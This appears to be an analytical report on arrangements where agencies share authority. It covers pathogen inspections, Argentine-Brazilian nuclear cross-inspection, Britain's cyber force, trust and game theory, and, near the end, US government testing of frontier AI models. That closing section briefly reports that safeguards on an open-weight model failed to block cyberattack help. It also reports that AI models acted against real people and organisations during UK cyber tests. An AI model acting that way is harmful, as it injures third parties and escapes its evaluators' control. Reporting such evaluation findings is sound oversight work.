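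Congress laid down how a laboratory registers for an overlap agent in section 8411 of the U.S. Code's *Title 7—Agriculture*:

1. The laboratory fills in one form with all the information that both agencies need, and sends it to whichever agency it prefers.
2. That agency promptly gives the other a copy.
3. The agency that received the form must obtain the other's concurrence that the laboratory meets the other's requirements.
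4. Both agencies must agree before anyone gets access to the agent. They use information from the Attorney General, whose department includes the FBI, which runs the background checks.
5. The receiving agency tells the other if it has refused the registration. If it grants one, both enter it in their national databases.

Either agency can stop the registration by refusing to concur, so a laboratory gains nothing by choosing the more lenient one. The section contains no tie-breaker, but safety hardly requires one, because a laboratory may not hold the agent without a registration. The burden of a deadlock falls on the researchers. The arrangement still has some of the weaknesses described above, because both agencies read the same form and rely on the same FBI check. The on-site inspection before registration is their main chance to find something the laboratory did not write down.

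The law lets each agency's staff carry out inspections for the other, with or without payment. The programme inspects before granting a registration and before each renewal, which happens at least every three years, and at least once in between. A visit may last a day with one or two inspectors, or a couple of weeks with up to ten. In 2024, according to the Federal Select Agent Program, the CDC conducted 119 inspections alone, APHIS conducted 24 alone, and they conducted 53 together.

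The CDC has far more staff and money than APHIS. At the end of 2024, it was the lead agency for 193 of the 230 registered organisations, and APHIS led for the other 37. When GAO examined the programme, the CDC had 51 inspector posts and a yearly budget of about $21 million, while APHIS had 11 posts and $5.5 million. APHIS had at one point asked a security specialist to inspect ventilation systems, which keep pathogens from escaping. An agency with so few specialists will find it hard to challenge its partner's technical judgement, even if the law gives it equal authority.

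### What GAO found in 2017

Both agencies own laboratories that the programme inspects. To avoid judging their own work, they agreed in 2012 that APHIS would lead every inspection of a CDC laboratory. In March 2015 they amended the agreement so that the CDC would lead inspections of all laboratories belonging to the agriculture department. APHIS nevertheless led at least three inspections of that department's laboratories later that year, including one of a laboratory that APHIS owned. Its officials told GAO that they had overlooked the amendment.

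Cross-inspection was also less independent than it looked. CDC inspectors still joined visits to the CDC's own laboratories because they knew more about human diseases than APHIS inspectors did, and some APHIS inspectors admitted that they depended on CDC colleagues to fill gaps in their knowledge. APHIS might therefore lead an inspection but rely on the CDC to interpret what it found.

Between 2003 and 2016 the programme suspended or revoked ten registrations, only one of which belonged to a federal laboratory. Neither department had ever fined a federal laboratory. The health department's inspector general thought such fines pointless because the government would be paying itself. Federal laboratories may have committed fewer serious violations, so these figures alone do not prove favouritism. But GAO also noted that the programme had failed to refer two incidents at health department laboratories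 in 2014 for investigation.

The agencies coordinated their daily work but did little joint planning. They had no common mission statement, strategy or staffing plan. The CDC tracked infections among laboratory workers and whether its reports were on time, while APHIS counted thefts, losses and releases. Inspectors interpreted the rules differently, both within each agency and between the two. One senior CDC official said the programme had always been in "reactive mode".

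In 2016 about 27 per cent of the CDC's laboratory inspection reports missed the programme's 30-day target, and the slowest took 224 working days. One laboratory told GAO it had lost a grant because the programme took more than a year to approve a change to its registration.

GAO's experts also questioned how inspectors used their time. The programme began as a response to terrorism, and its inspectors spent many hours counting vials and checking inventories. The experts pointed out that a thief could take a little material from a vial and grow more of it elsewhere without changing the count. No laboratory had reported a theft since reporting became mandatory in 2003, but several had experienced serious safety failures.

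In the worst of these, the Defence Department discovered in May 2015 that one of its laboratories had mistakenly sent live anthrax to almost 200 other laboratories over twelve years, though nobody fell seriously ill or died. Anthrax is an overlap agent, so two regulators were responsible for it. But the programme relied on laboratories to verify that their own procedures worked, including those for killing bacteria before shipment. A second regulator that trusted the same assurances could not add much protection. New regulations in January 2017 required laboratories to validate such procedures.

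### What the agencies changed

GAO made eleven recommendations, and both departments accepted them. GAO has since closed all eleven as implemented.

In December 2017 the agencies adopted a joint procedure for cross-inspections. Their directors now meet every two weeks to schedule visits, and staff check before and after each visit that it has the right lead agency. However, the new rule covers only laboratories that APHIS owns, while the one APHIS had overlooked covered all of the agriculture department's laboratories. APHIS may therefore again inspect laboratories run by another agency in the department.

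An outside review of the programme's independence followed in 2019 and made eight recommendations. By September 2020 the agencies had realigned APHIS's reporting lines, begun scheduling inspections by risk, and developed joint training courses for new and experienced inspectors. They also became faster at issuing inspection reports. According to APHIS, both agencies issued at least 95 per cent of them on time in 2024, for the eighth year in a row at the CDC and the sixth at APHIS.

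These are mostly changes in procedure, and both agencies still contain laboratories as well as inspectors. Britain removed that conflict by giving the safety of human and animal pathogens to the Health and Safety Executive, an independent regulator that owns none of the laboratories it inspects. A separate office handles security against terrorists. This arrangement gives laboratory safety the full attention of one body, but leaves no second regulator to check its judgments.

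The American programme reports that since 2003, work with select agents in regulated laboratories has caused no deaths among laboratory workers and no known illnesses in the general public. The programme compiles this record itself, largely from laboratories' own reports, but an outbreak caused by one of these agents would be difficult to conceal. The record cannot show how much having two regulators contributed to these results.

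### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil both developed uranium enrichment in secret in the 1970s and 1980s, and neither belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty at the time. On 18 July 1991 they founded ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, to verify that each was using its nuclear material only for peaceful purposes.

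A four-member commission governs ABACC. Argentina and Brazil each appoint two members, so neither can outvote the other. A permanent secretariat in Rio de Janeiro does the daily work, and its most senior Argentine and most senior Brazilian swap the posts of secretary and deputy every year. Each secretary therefore has good reason to avoid setting precedents that the other country could exploit when it takes over the post.

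Argentine inspectors check Brazilian facilities, and Brazilian inspectors check Argentine ones. Most are specialists from their own country's nuclear institutions, and the secretariat calls them up for individual missions. They compare a plant's records with the material on site, take samples, and check seals and cameras. In the American pathogen programme, loyalty to one's own agency was a reason to doubt an inspection, but in ABACC loyalty to one's own country is a reason to trust it, because each inspector's government wants to know what the other country is doing.

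ABACC's inspection workload has been steady and split almost evenly between Argentina and Brazil. ABACC's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) counts 111 inspections, 55 in Argentina and 56 in Brazil. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists 112 inspections and 61 visits to verify design information supplied by operators, and states that the agency completed its whole plan for the year. ABACC's website lists 98 inspectors and 45 surveillance cameras. Equal numbers of inspections make it easy for either government to see that it is not inspected more often than its neighbour, though they do not guarantee equal scrutiny, since an enrichment plant needs far more attention than a small research laboratory.

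If inspectors find a discrepancy, the commission asks the country concerned to correct it but cannot compel it to do so. The commission's two members from that country could presumably block a finding they disliked. If one party breaks the founding agreement, the other may suspend or end it and inform the United Nations and the Organization of American States. That threat is credible only while both governments think they would lose more from a renewed nuclear rivalry than from admitting a fault.

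Another weakness of cross-inspection is that two neighbours might overlook each other's irregularities to keep outsiders away, and an agency that belonged only to them could not reassure anyone else. In December 1991 Argentina, Brazil and ABACC therefore signed a four-party agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate. The agreement came into force in 1994. The IAEA does its own verification in both countries and draws its own conclusions, but it coordinates with ABACC so that plants don't have to go through every inspection twice.

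The two inspectorates often visit together and share some equipment, which saves money but makes their evidence less independent. If a shared camera fails or someone tampers with it, it may mislead both. The IAEA's right to reach its own conclusions is useful only if the agency also has enough measurements of its own to support them.

ABACC's presence has not given outsiders unlimited access either. In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, saying it had to protect commercial secrets. After months of argument, the IAEA accepted a compromise that let it monitor the uranium without a full view of the machines. Brazil could still offer the reassurance that a neighbour was already inspecting its facilities, which a country answering only to the IAEA could not have done.

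### Britain's joint cyber force

The United Kingdom created the National Cyber Force in 2020 to carry out offensive cyber operations against hostile states, terrorists and criminals. The force describes itself as a partnership between defence and intelligence (National Cyber Force, 2021). Its main partners are the Ministry of Defence and GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency. The Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) and the ministry's research laboratory also take part.

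Staff from all four organisations work "under one unified command", according to the National Cyber Force's *About us* page. An operation therefore doesn't need approval from two commanders. Defence and intelligence are equals mainly above the force, where GCHQ answers to the Foreign Secretary and the armed forces to the Defence Secretary. If the two ministers disagreed about an operation, the Prime Minister could settle it, since he can dismiss either one.

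The force's first commander, James Babbage, had made his career at GCHQ. The second, Air Vice-Marshal Tim Neal-Hopes, came from the armed forces. This looks like the start of an alternation similar to ABACC's, though two appointments are too few to establish a custom.

The British design avoids one difficulty of the dual-hat arrangement at the NSA and Cyber Command, because GCHQ has its own director, who can object if an attack on a foreign network would deprive the agency of a valuable source. The director can also take the objection to a minister who isn't responsible for the armed forces. The commander still benefits from having the spies and the military planners in one organisation. Decisions are probably slower when the partners disagree, but the public can't measure the delay.

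The government first published the National Cyber Force's operating principles in April 2023, in *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice*. RUSI's *Evaluating the National Cyber Force's 'Responsible Cyber Power in Practice'* gathered reactions from six experts. Individual operations remain largely secret, so outsiders cannot tell how often GCHQ has objected to a military request, or who prevailed.

The balance may also be shifting. In 2025 the Defence Secretary, John Healey, announced a new military cyber command to coordinate offensive capabilities (The Week, *How will the MoD's new cyber command unit work?*). If that command acquires its own specialists and tools, the Ministry of Defence will depend less on GCHQ and may be less willing to compromise with it.

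## What trust does, and how long shared arrangements last

The 1961 agreement on spy satellites had no rule for breaking a tie, yet its first two directors never deadlocked. The 1963 charter gave a single director much wider powers, and within weeks a CIA manager declined to follow his order. Written terms explain only part of how a shared arrangement works. People tend to call the rest trust, a word that covers several expectations, and an agency can hold one of them without the others.

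### Three kinds of trust

In *Determinants of Trust in Supplier Relations*, Sako and Helper (1996) surveyed just over 1,000 suppliers of car parts in the United States and Japan. They define trust as the expectation that a partner who is free to do otherwise will behave in a mutually acceptable way. Competence trust is the belief that the partner can do what it promises. Goodwill trust is the belief that it will look for ways to help both sides and will not take unfair advantage. Contractual trust is the belief that it will keep its agreements.

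A partner may keep an agreement out of honesty or because breaking it would harm its own interests. The second reason matters more to the people who draft a charter agreement between two agencies, because they can write penalties into it. This lets them create confidence in the rules, which the economist Oliver Williamson would not have called trust. He wanted to keep that word for personal relationships in which nobody monitors anybody. Sako and Helper reply that organisations that trust each other often monitor each other closely from time to time, as some married couples do. Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other's nuclear plants, are probably an example.

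Competence trust can fill the gaps a charter leaves about technical work. No charter can list every test a partner should run, but an agency that trusts its partner's skill can accept the results without repeating the tests. The law on dangerous pathogens lets the CDC and APHIS carry out inspections for each other, which helps only if each considers the other's inspectors competent. But competence trust doesn't settle who pays or who may publish, because a skilled laboratory can still hide a bad result.

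Goodwill trust helps in situations that the drafters of an agreement did not foresee. Sako and Helper give the example of a supplier that withholds vital technical information, which may not break the contract but does violate its spirit. Agencies working on secret technologies face this problem constantly, because no one can list future discoveries when writing a duty to keep a partner informed. Goodwill also helps when a task belongs to neither side or a decision cannot wait for the paperwork. It is less useful for appointments and budgets, where the two agencies' interests differ most openly.

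Confidence in the rules works better in those conflicts. An agency can depend on its partner if it knows that the partner cannot cut the joint budget or dismiss the joint director on its own, and that a superior must settle disputes by a fixed date. But someone has to be able to enforce the rules, or the parties are back to relying on goodwill. American agencies' memoranda of understanding are generally unenforceable in court, and the military faced no penalty in 1951 when it asked President Truman for nuclear weapons without telling the civilian commission that held them.

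Adding penalties has its own risks. Malhotra and Lumineau (2011), in *Trust and collaboration in the aftermath of conflict*, studied 102 contract disputes that one law firm in Western Europe had handled between 1991 and 2005. They sorted each contract's clauses into control clauses, which covered matters such as confidentiality, termination and lawsuits, and coordination clauses, which required regular written reports and prompt notice of any departure from the agreement. They then read 2,293 messages between the disputing firms and counted how many expressed trust in the other side's competence or goodwill.

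When contracts had more control clauses, firms tended to trust each other's competence more but each other's goodwill less, and on balance they were less likely to want to continue working together. Coordination clauses raised trust in competence and made the relationship more likely to continue. The researchers had expected these clauses to raise trust in goodwill too, but reported no such gain. The parties showed any intention of continuing in only 29 of the 102 cases.

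The firms chose their own clauses, and those that already distrusted each other may have asked for more controls. Malhotra and Lumineau tried to allow for this by repeating the analysis without firms that had worked together before, and got consistent results. All the firms were already in dispute, so the study cannot show which clauses prevent disputes. Agencies also usually cannot leave an arrangement as firms can, and are more likely to stay and answer each other's requests slowly. The results still give agencies a reason to negotiate reporting schedules and notice periods as carefully as sanctions.

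### Sharing information as a repeated game

The prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory, shows why two agencies may withhold information from each other even when both would gain from sharing it. *Repeated Games*, a teaching text, applies the problem to two firms that can bid high or low, and the same payoffs apply to two agencies deciding whether to share information.

Suppose agencies A and B each decide once a year whether to share what they have learned. If both share, each gains R = 3. If both withhold, each gains P = 1. If A withholds while B shares, A gains T = 5 because it learns B's secrets and keeps its own, and B gains nothing. The payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

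If they play only once, A does better by withholding, whether or not B shares. A gets 5 instead of 3 if B shares, and 1 instead of 0 if B withholds. B reasons the same way, so both withhold and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by sharing.

Repetition can change this because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains, a player can use each move to reward or punish the other's earlier ones. Suppose each agency shares until the other withholds once, and from then on withholds for good. Let w be the weight an agency puts on next year's gains compared with this year's. Sharing every year is then worth R + wR + w²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − w). Withholding now brings T once and P in every later year. Sharing is at least as good if

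R/(1 − w) ≥ T + wP/(1 − w)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − w) and rearranging gives

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the numbers above, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. An agency that cheats gains an extra 2 this year and loses 2 in every year that follows. If it values each year's gains at half the previous year's, the gain and the losses balance. If it values future gains more highly than that, it does better by sharing.

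Cooperation can hold once the threshold is passed, but it may not begin. Two agencies that have always withheld information may go on doing so at any weight, because neither gains by sharing alone. Sako and Helper suggest that the stronger partner should go first, since the weaker one may feel too exposed to share without an immediate return. They also expect one-way requests for information to arouse suspicion, because the weaker side will see them as an attempt at control.

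The model also assumes that each agency finds out within the year whether the other has shared, but in secret programmes this often doesn't happen. The director of the spy satellite office learned of one set of CIA studies only at a contractor's briefing. If cheating stays hidden for one more year, the cheating agency collects T twice before the punishment starts. Cooperation then requires w² to be at least 0.5, which raises the threshold for w from 0.5 to about 0.71. A right to inspect the partner's work is therefore useful even if inspectors rarely find anything, because it shortens the time in which an agency can benefit from cheating.

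### When officials leave

The weight people give the future depends partly on how long they expect to deal with each other. If an agency's basic weight is 0.9 and its counterpart has a 0.25 chance of leaving in any year, the counterpart stays four years on average. Next year's gains from the relationship count only if the counterpart is still there, so the effective weight is 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. Cooperation can hold because this is above 0.5. If the chance of leaving is 0.5 a year, the effective weight falls to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and cooperation fails. The threshold is a yearly chance of leaving of about 0.44, or an average stay of two and a quarter years.

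This calculation allows for only one official leaving. Suppose the official on the other side also has a 0.25 chance of leaving each year, and cares only about what happens while in office. The probability that both will still be there next year is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56, which lowers the effective weight to 0.506. Two officials who each stay four years on average can therefore only just sustain cooperation, and could not do so if cheating took an extra year to discover.

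The calculation assumes that successors do not inherit the relationship. A new official neither rewards past sharing nor punishes past withholding, so the two sides' behavior before a departure has no effect on what happens after it. This exaggerates what happens in most agencies, but the spy satellite office came close to it when Bissell left the CIA and his successor there had neither his authority nor his friendship with his Air Force counterpart.

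Forgetting the past can also help states cooperate. *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments* (McGillivray and Smith, 2000) applies the repeated prisoner's dilemma to states whose leaders refuse to cooperate with a foreign leader who has cheated, but are willing to start again with that leader's successor. Citizens then have a reason to remove a leader who cheats, because cooperation can resume afterwards. The fear of removal makes leaders who answer to their citizens more reliable partners. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* (McGillivray and Smith, 2005) extends the idea to a noisier setting in which states can cheat by degrees.

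Voters cannot directly remove an agency head who withholds files from another agency, and they would rarely hear about it. A President or minister could remove the agency head. The effect on grudges applies more directly to agencies, since a quarrel between two officials may end when one of them leaves. The satellite agencies worked together better after the main opponents left in 1965, though that year's new charter may also have helped.

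### How a relationship can outlast its founders

Written rules help a successor inherit the relationship. If the charter states what each agency must share and by when, and a log shows what each has shared, a new official can see what the partner is owed and carry on. In the earlier case, the counterpart has a 0.5 chance of leaving each year. If half of all successors continue the relationship as they found it, it survives a given year with a probability of 0.75, and the effective weight returns to 0.675. With these payoffs, it would be enough for one successor in nine to continue. Rules can therefore make a difference without binding every successor, although real agencies may need more than one in nine, since the payoffs in the example are invented.

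Staff below the top officials also watch for departures. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover on Child Welfare Workforce Initiatives*, from QIC-WD, an American project on child-welfare agencies, describes caseworkers and managers who expected unpopular reforms to fade when the leadership changed and decided to "just wait it out". It advises agencies to keep a formal record of their initiatives and plan for a change of leader from the start. The paper covers reforms inside single agencies, but a specialist who dislikes sharing files with a rival has the same reason to wait.

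Staff exchanges create relationships between agencies that do not depend on their leaders. They also give each agency some officials who know how the other works and can judge whether a refusal is reasonable. *Managers' Career Paths and Interlocal Collaboration* (2023) tested a related idea on 14 cities in China's Pearl River Delta, using data on each pair of cities over time. City leaders often move between cities, and the study found that these career paths had a substantive effect on environmental collaboration. However, the cities have common superiors, who may both move the officials and encourage the agreements. Exchanges between military and civilian agencies are also harder to arrange, because visitors need security clearances and the host agency may fear that they will remain loyal to their home agency.

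A joint budget changes the payoffs. If a partner can stop contributing as soon as it discovers that the other is withholding information, the payoff from withholding alone might fall from 5 to 4. The threshold then falls to (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or one third, and cooperation can survive even when half the officials leave each year. But a partner can also use this power to delay work for other reasons. In 1962 the Air Force's satellite team held back its own money while it waited for the CIA to pay, and two contractors ran out of funds.

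Business offers some evidence that organisations can trust each other after the people who started the relationship have left. Sako and Helper cite case studies of Toyota's close ties with its long-term suppliers, and of American construction companies that work together repeatedly and rely more on trust than on enforceable guarantees. Those firms expect more orders, which gives each new manager a reason to maintain the relationship. An official who takes over a relationship at an agency needs a comparable reason, such as information the agency cannot get elsewhere.

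### How often American agencies end

Political scientists long assumed that government agencies almost never die. Herbert Kaufman's 1976 study found that only 27 of 421 had been terminated. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, objected that Kaufman's sample left out agencies created after 1923 that had ended before 1973, and so overrepresented durable ones. Lewis followed 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, 251 of which had ended by 1997. His article gives this as 62 per cent, but 251 of 426 is 59 per cent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

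Lewis estimated that an agency's risk of termination in any year was about 67 per cent higher when the President was from a different party than the President in office when the agency was created. The risk was about twice as high when one party controlled both the White House and the House of Representatives as when control was divided, and about two and a half times as high in wartime as in peacetime. It was highest after control of both the White House and the House passed from one party to the other. Agencies in that position were about 20 per cent less likely to survive for ten years.

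Congress created some of the agencies by statute, while Presidents and departments set up others by executive action. The statutory agencies were about half as likely to be terminated in a given year. Lewis explains that abolishing them takes a new law, and that they can more easily gain support on congressional committees. A statute may also be a sign of support that would have protected the agency anyway, so creating a new arrangement by statute may not in itself bring the whole benefit.

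Lewis's figures suggest why a relationship between two organisations is safer than one between two people. He counted 251 terminations over roughly 6,500 agency-years, a risk of about 4 per cent a year, compared with the 25 per cent chance of departure in the example above. If a sharing arrangement belonged fully to two agencies and ended only when one of them did, the effective weight would be 0.9 × 0.96 × 0.96, or about 0.83. Cooperation would then hold comfortably, even if cheating took a year to discover.

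That comparison is limited because Lewis studied whole agencies, not agreements between them. He counted an agency as ended if it lost its name, place and functions together, even if its staff and some of its work carried on elsewhere. Most functions do move to another agency. He also took his list from the government's published manual, which could hardly have included the spy satellite office before the government admitted in 1992 that it existed. His evidence on party turnover and statutes applies reasonably well to open American bodies such as CAISI, poorly to secret offices, and hardly at all to agreements between states.

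Lewis's results also raise doubt about using an agency's design to bind future politicians. Congress may give two agencies a shared power so that neither party can capture it, but a later majority can abolish one of the agencies, leaving less protection than Congress intended. Lewis suggests that detailed statutes, procedures or budget rules might work better.

### Companies with two chief executives

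Co-directors of a government office closely resemble pairs of chief executives who run a company together. Krause, Priem and Love (2015), in *Who's in charge here?*, examined 71 such pairs at publicly traded American firms between 2000 and 2010. Executives with equal titles often have unequal power, so they estimated each executive's power from salary, years at the firm, shareholding and whether the executive also chaired the board. They then compared the gap in power within each pair with the firm's later performance.

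According to strategy+business' *Who's the Boss?*, firms led by two executives did better as the gap in influence between them widened, up to a point. Firms whose executives had equal influence went on to earn a slightly negative return on equity, the profit made on shareholders' money. When the gap became very large, performance fell, perhaps because the weaker executive stopped contributing and the two no longer communicated well. The analysis controlled for each firm's debt, size and acquisitions, and for how long the two executives had served together.

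Matozza and D'Amico (2020), in *When does co-leadership drive innovation?*, found a similar curve for research and development spending at American firms between 2000 and 2016. Their work adds less than it seems to, because the two studies cover overlapping periods and Matozza wrote part of the article while visiting the university where Krause worked. A firm can also spend more on research without inventing anything useful.

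In *A Reconsideration of Corporate Monarchy*, Hübner and Gausling argue for sharing power and object to the way Krause and colleagues measured it. The method treats power as the capacity to impose one's will, which leaves open whether a powerful executive ever uses it. They point instead to Arena, Ferris and Unlu (2011), who studied 111 firms and found that investors reacted well to the appointment of joint chief executives. Both results could be true, since the 2011 study compared shared with sole leadership, while Krause and colleagues compared different kinds of shared leadership.

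Researchers also disagree about how long such pairs last. Arena and colleagues put the average at about 4.5 years, roughly the same as for sole chief executives. Ferris gave similar figures in Chief Executive's *Two for the Road*, but they come from the same research team. Fortune (2020) found a median of only 2.1 years at the thousand largest American companies, against 4.9 for its comparison group. Only 13 pairs were serving at those companies in 2019, so a few short partnerships could change the figure substantially. The American Association for Physician Leadership published a more favourable account of the model, but it also urged caution because the evidence came from fewer than 100 companies over 25 years.

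The most useful result for a government office with two directors is that exactly equal power seems to work poorly for running an organisation. This supports giving one director the last word on daily operations. But a company's board can dismiss either chief executive, and both work for the same firm, whereas government co-directors often answer to different superiors and may return to different agencies. Profit also measures only part of what a government wants from shared authority. If the second director is there to stop a dangerous release, the arrangement may be meant to cause delays that would hurt a company's results.

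### Research on collaboration between agencies

Selden (2006) studied collaboration between organisations that provide early care and education. Closer collaboration had a positive and statistically significant effect on pay and staff turnover, which presumably means that fewer people left. This is only indirect evidence on how long collaboration lasts, because the study treats turnover as a result of collaboration, not as a reason for ending it.

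The agencies in the study also had little to hide from each other. A nursery that shares its training budget with a public programme loses nothing if the partner learns how it works, whereas an intelligence agency may lose a source. None of the research described here tests the repeated-game argument directly, which would mean following many agreements between agencies, recording when each official left, and checking whether the sharing stopped soon afterwards.

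### How long the historical arrangements lasted

The cases from nuclear weapons, satellites, reactors, pathogens and cyber operations show what ended or changed particular arrangements, but they can't replace such a test.

| Arrangement | Start | Major revisions | End or present state | Legal basis | Tie-breaker | What triggered change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian custody of US nuclear weapons | 1946 | Transfers to the military, 1951–59; emergency rules, 1956 | Ended 1966–67 | Statute that let the President order transfers | President | Korean War, demands for readiness, new weapon designs |
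| Nuclear Weapons Council | 1986 | Wider duties, 2022 and 2025 | In force | Statute | None in the statute | Auditors' findings and delays |
| CIA and Air Force satellites | 1961 | New charters, 1962, 1963 and 1965 | Separate agency programmes ended in 1992; the office survives | Agreements between agency heads | None stated in 1961; President in 1962; disputed from 1963; executive committee from 1965 | Departures and quarrels over control |
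| Naval Reactors | 1949 | Executive order, 1982; defence act for 1985; place within the NNSA, 1999 | In force | Two appointments, later an order fixed by statute | None stated; presumably the President | Rickover's departure; reorganisation of the Energy Department |
| NSA and Cyber Command | 2010 | Conditions on a split, 2016; funding ban, 2025 | In force | Defence Secretary's order, later limits set by statute | The official who holds both posts | Attempts to separate the posts |
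| Thor missiles in Britain | 1958 | None known | Ended 1963 | Agreement between two governments | None; either could block a launch | Obsolete missiles |
| Select-agent programme | 2002 | Inspection rules, 2012, 2015 and 2017 | In force | Statute and an agreement between agencies | None; both must agree | Conflicts of interest and auditors' criticism |
| ABACC | 1991 | Four-party agreement with the IAEA in force, 1994 | In force | Treaty | None | Need to reassure other countries |
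| UK National Cyber Force | 2020 | Separate military cyber command announced, 2025 | In force | Government decision | Prime Minister, above two ministers | Plan to coordinate military cyber work |

The nine cases in the table are included because laws, auditors or declassified histories documented them. A secret arrangement that collapsed after a few months may have left no public record, so the table probably makes sharing look more durable than it is. An average lifespan, however, would understate how long these arrangements last, because six of the nine are still running. The cases are also not independent of each other, since six are purely American, the United States was also a party to the Thor agreement, and several involve the same departments.

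With those cautions, an arrangement's legal basis seems to affect how long it lasts. The first three satellite charters, which agency heads could replace by signing new ones, lasted about eight, ten and twenty-nine months. Most of the arrangements based on a statute or treaty have lasted for decades. But a statute protects only the parts of an arrangement that it covers. The 1946 Act, for example, made the Atomic Energy Commission hard to abolish but let the President remove bombs from its custody by order.

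The pathogen programme and ABACC have both lasted without a tie-breaker, probably because a deadlock does them little harm. A laboratory waits for its registration, or an inspectors' question stays open for another month. The satellite office could not wait when its contractors had run out of money. An arrangement that has to act quickly needs a tie-breaker more than one whose main power is to refuse.

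Major revisions followed the departure of an important official at both the satellite office and Naval Reactors. The satellite agencies rewrote their terms and went on quarrelling, while at Naval Reactors the government wrote Rickover's existing practice into an order that his successors inherited. ABACC has also outlasted many changes of president in Argentina and Brazil. These cases fit the view that turnover does the most damage where successors have nothing to inherit, but they are too few to confirm it.

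In several cases, an organisation and its arrangement for sharing authority lasted for different lengths of time. The spy satellite office still exists, but its separate CIA, Air Force and Navy programmes ended in 1992. The Atomic Energy Commission no longer exists, and would presumably count as a termination in Lewis's data. But the joint office for naval reactors outlived it, with the Department of Energy taking the Commission's place. The division between the agency that makes warheads and the services that hold them also survived.

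Sharing can also end in practice while it continues in law. From 1957 military officers acted as the Commission's custodians at every dispersed weapons site, so the Commission still had legal custody of bombs that its own civilians no longer guarded. A list of organisations and laws would not show this change, so dating the end of sharing requires finding out when the second body lost the practical ability to refuse.

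## Who tests frontier AI models now

The American government first tested frontier AI models through a small civilian office in the Commerce Department, which invited the security agencies to help. In June 2026 an executive order gave the Director of the NSA the central decision about models with advanced hacking abilities and gave Commerce a right to be consulted. Under both arrangements, companies choose whether to hand over their models.

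### What a government evaluation involves

Only the developer has a model before release, so outsiders need the developer's permission to test it. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, gets that permission through voluntary agreements. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. Under the terms described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* on 5 May 2026, CAISI can examine models before and after public release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased.

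The public version of a model normally refuses to help someone carry out a break-in or make a poison. Evaluators with only that version would learn how well the refusals work, but not what the model could do for someone who got past them. Developers therefore often give CAISI a version with weaker safeguards or none.

Some tests have to be secret because the questions would reveal sensitive information. For example, testers checking whether a model could break into a military network may want to use a weakness that foreign spies have not yet found. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments, and specialists from other agencies may take part.

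After testing, the evaluators tell the developer what they found so it can fix the model before criminals find the same faults. OpenAI said its work with NIST gave it insight into two new vulnerabilities, according to CyberScoop. This help gives companies a good reason to volunteer, though they are free to ignore the advice.

CAISI needs no agreement to test an open-weight model, because the developer publishes the files needed to run and modify it. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes it as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It performed about as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and was close in hacking to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

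The assessment places models on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. If a model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 200 points higher would solve it about 76 per cent of the time (about 3.2 to 1), and a model 400 points higher about 91 per cent of the time (10 to 1).

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards and found that they did not prevent the model from helping to develop cyberattacks, and that they blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of comparable American models. GLM-5.2 seemed harder to hijack or trick than other Chinese open-weight models. This offers limited protection, as NIST acknowledged, because people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards.

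AI agents, which carry out many steps without a person directing each one, are harder to test. Sayash Kapoor, who researches agent evaluations, told AP that older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. An evaluator who doesn't read all the steps may miss a serious mistake. No standard process yet exists for testing how safely agents behave in the real world.

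The tests can also do harm, so an agency that tests AI agents has to be good at containing them. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, Britain's equivalent of CAISI, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had acted against real people and organisations during its cyber tests. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reported that the institute had changed its procedures as a result.

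### From the AI Safety Institute to five agreements

CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. It then evaluated models jointly with its British counterpart, UK AISI, which published their evaluation of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024.

In October 2024 Biden issued a national security memorandum that divided the work by subject. It made the institute, a civilian office, the developers' main contact for voluntary testing, and assigned the most sensitive tests to the agencies that held the secrets. The NSA was to develop rapid classified tests of models' offensive cyber abilities, and the Department of Energy was to do the same for nuclear and radiological dangers.

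A month later the institute set up a taskforce to bring these agencies together, called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its first members:

- the Department of Defense, including the NSA and the office for digital technology and AI
- the Energy Department, with ten of its laboratories
- the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, and its parent, the homeland security department
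- the National Institutes of Health

The institute chaired the taskforce. Members were to develop new tests, assess risks together and run joint red-teaming exercises, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. The announcement included no procedure for resolving disagreements, which probably mattered little while the taskforce only gave advice and could not stop a release.

The arrangement survived the change of president, although no law established the institute or its duties. In June 2025 Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute CAISI and kept it inside NIST as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government, according to NIST (2025). By May 2026, TRAINS had participants from more than ten agencies.

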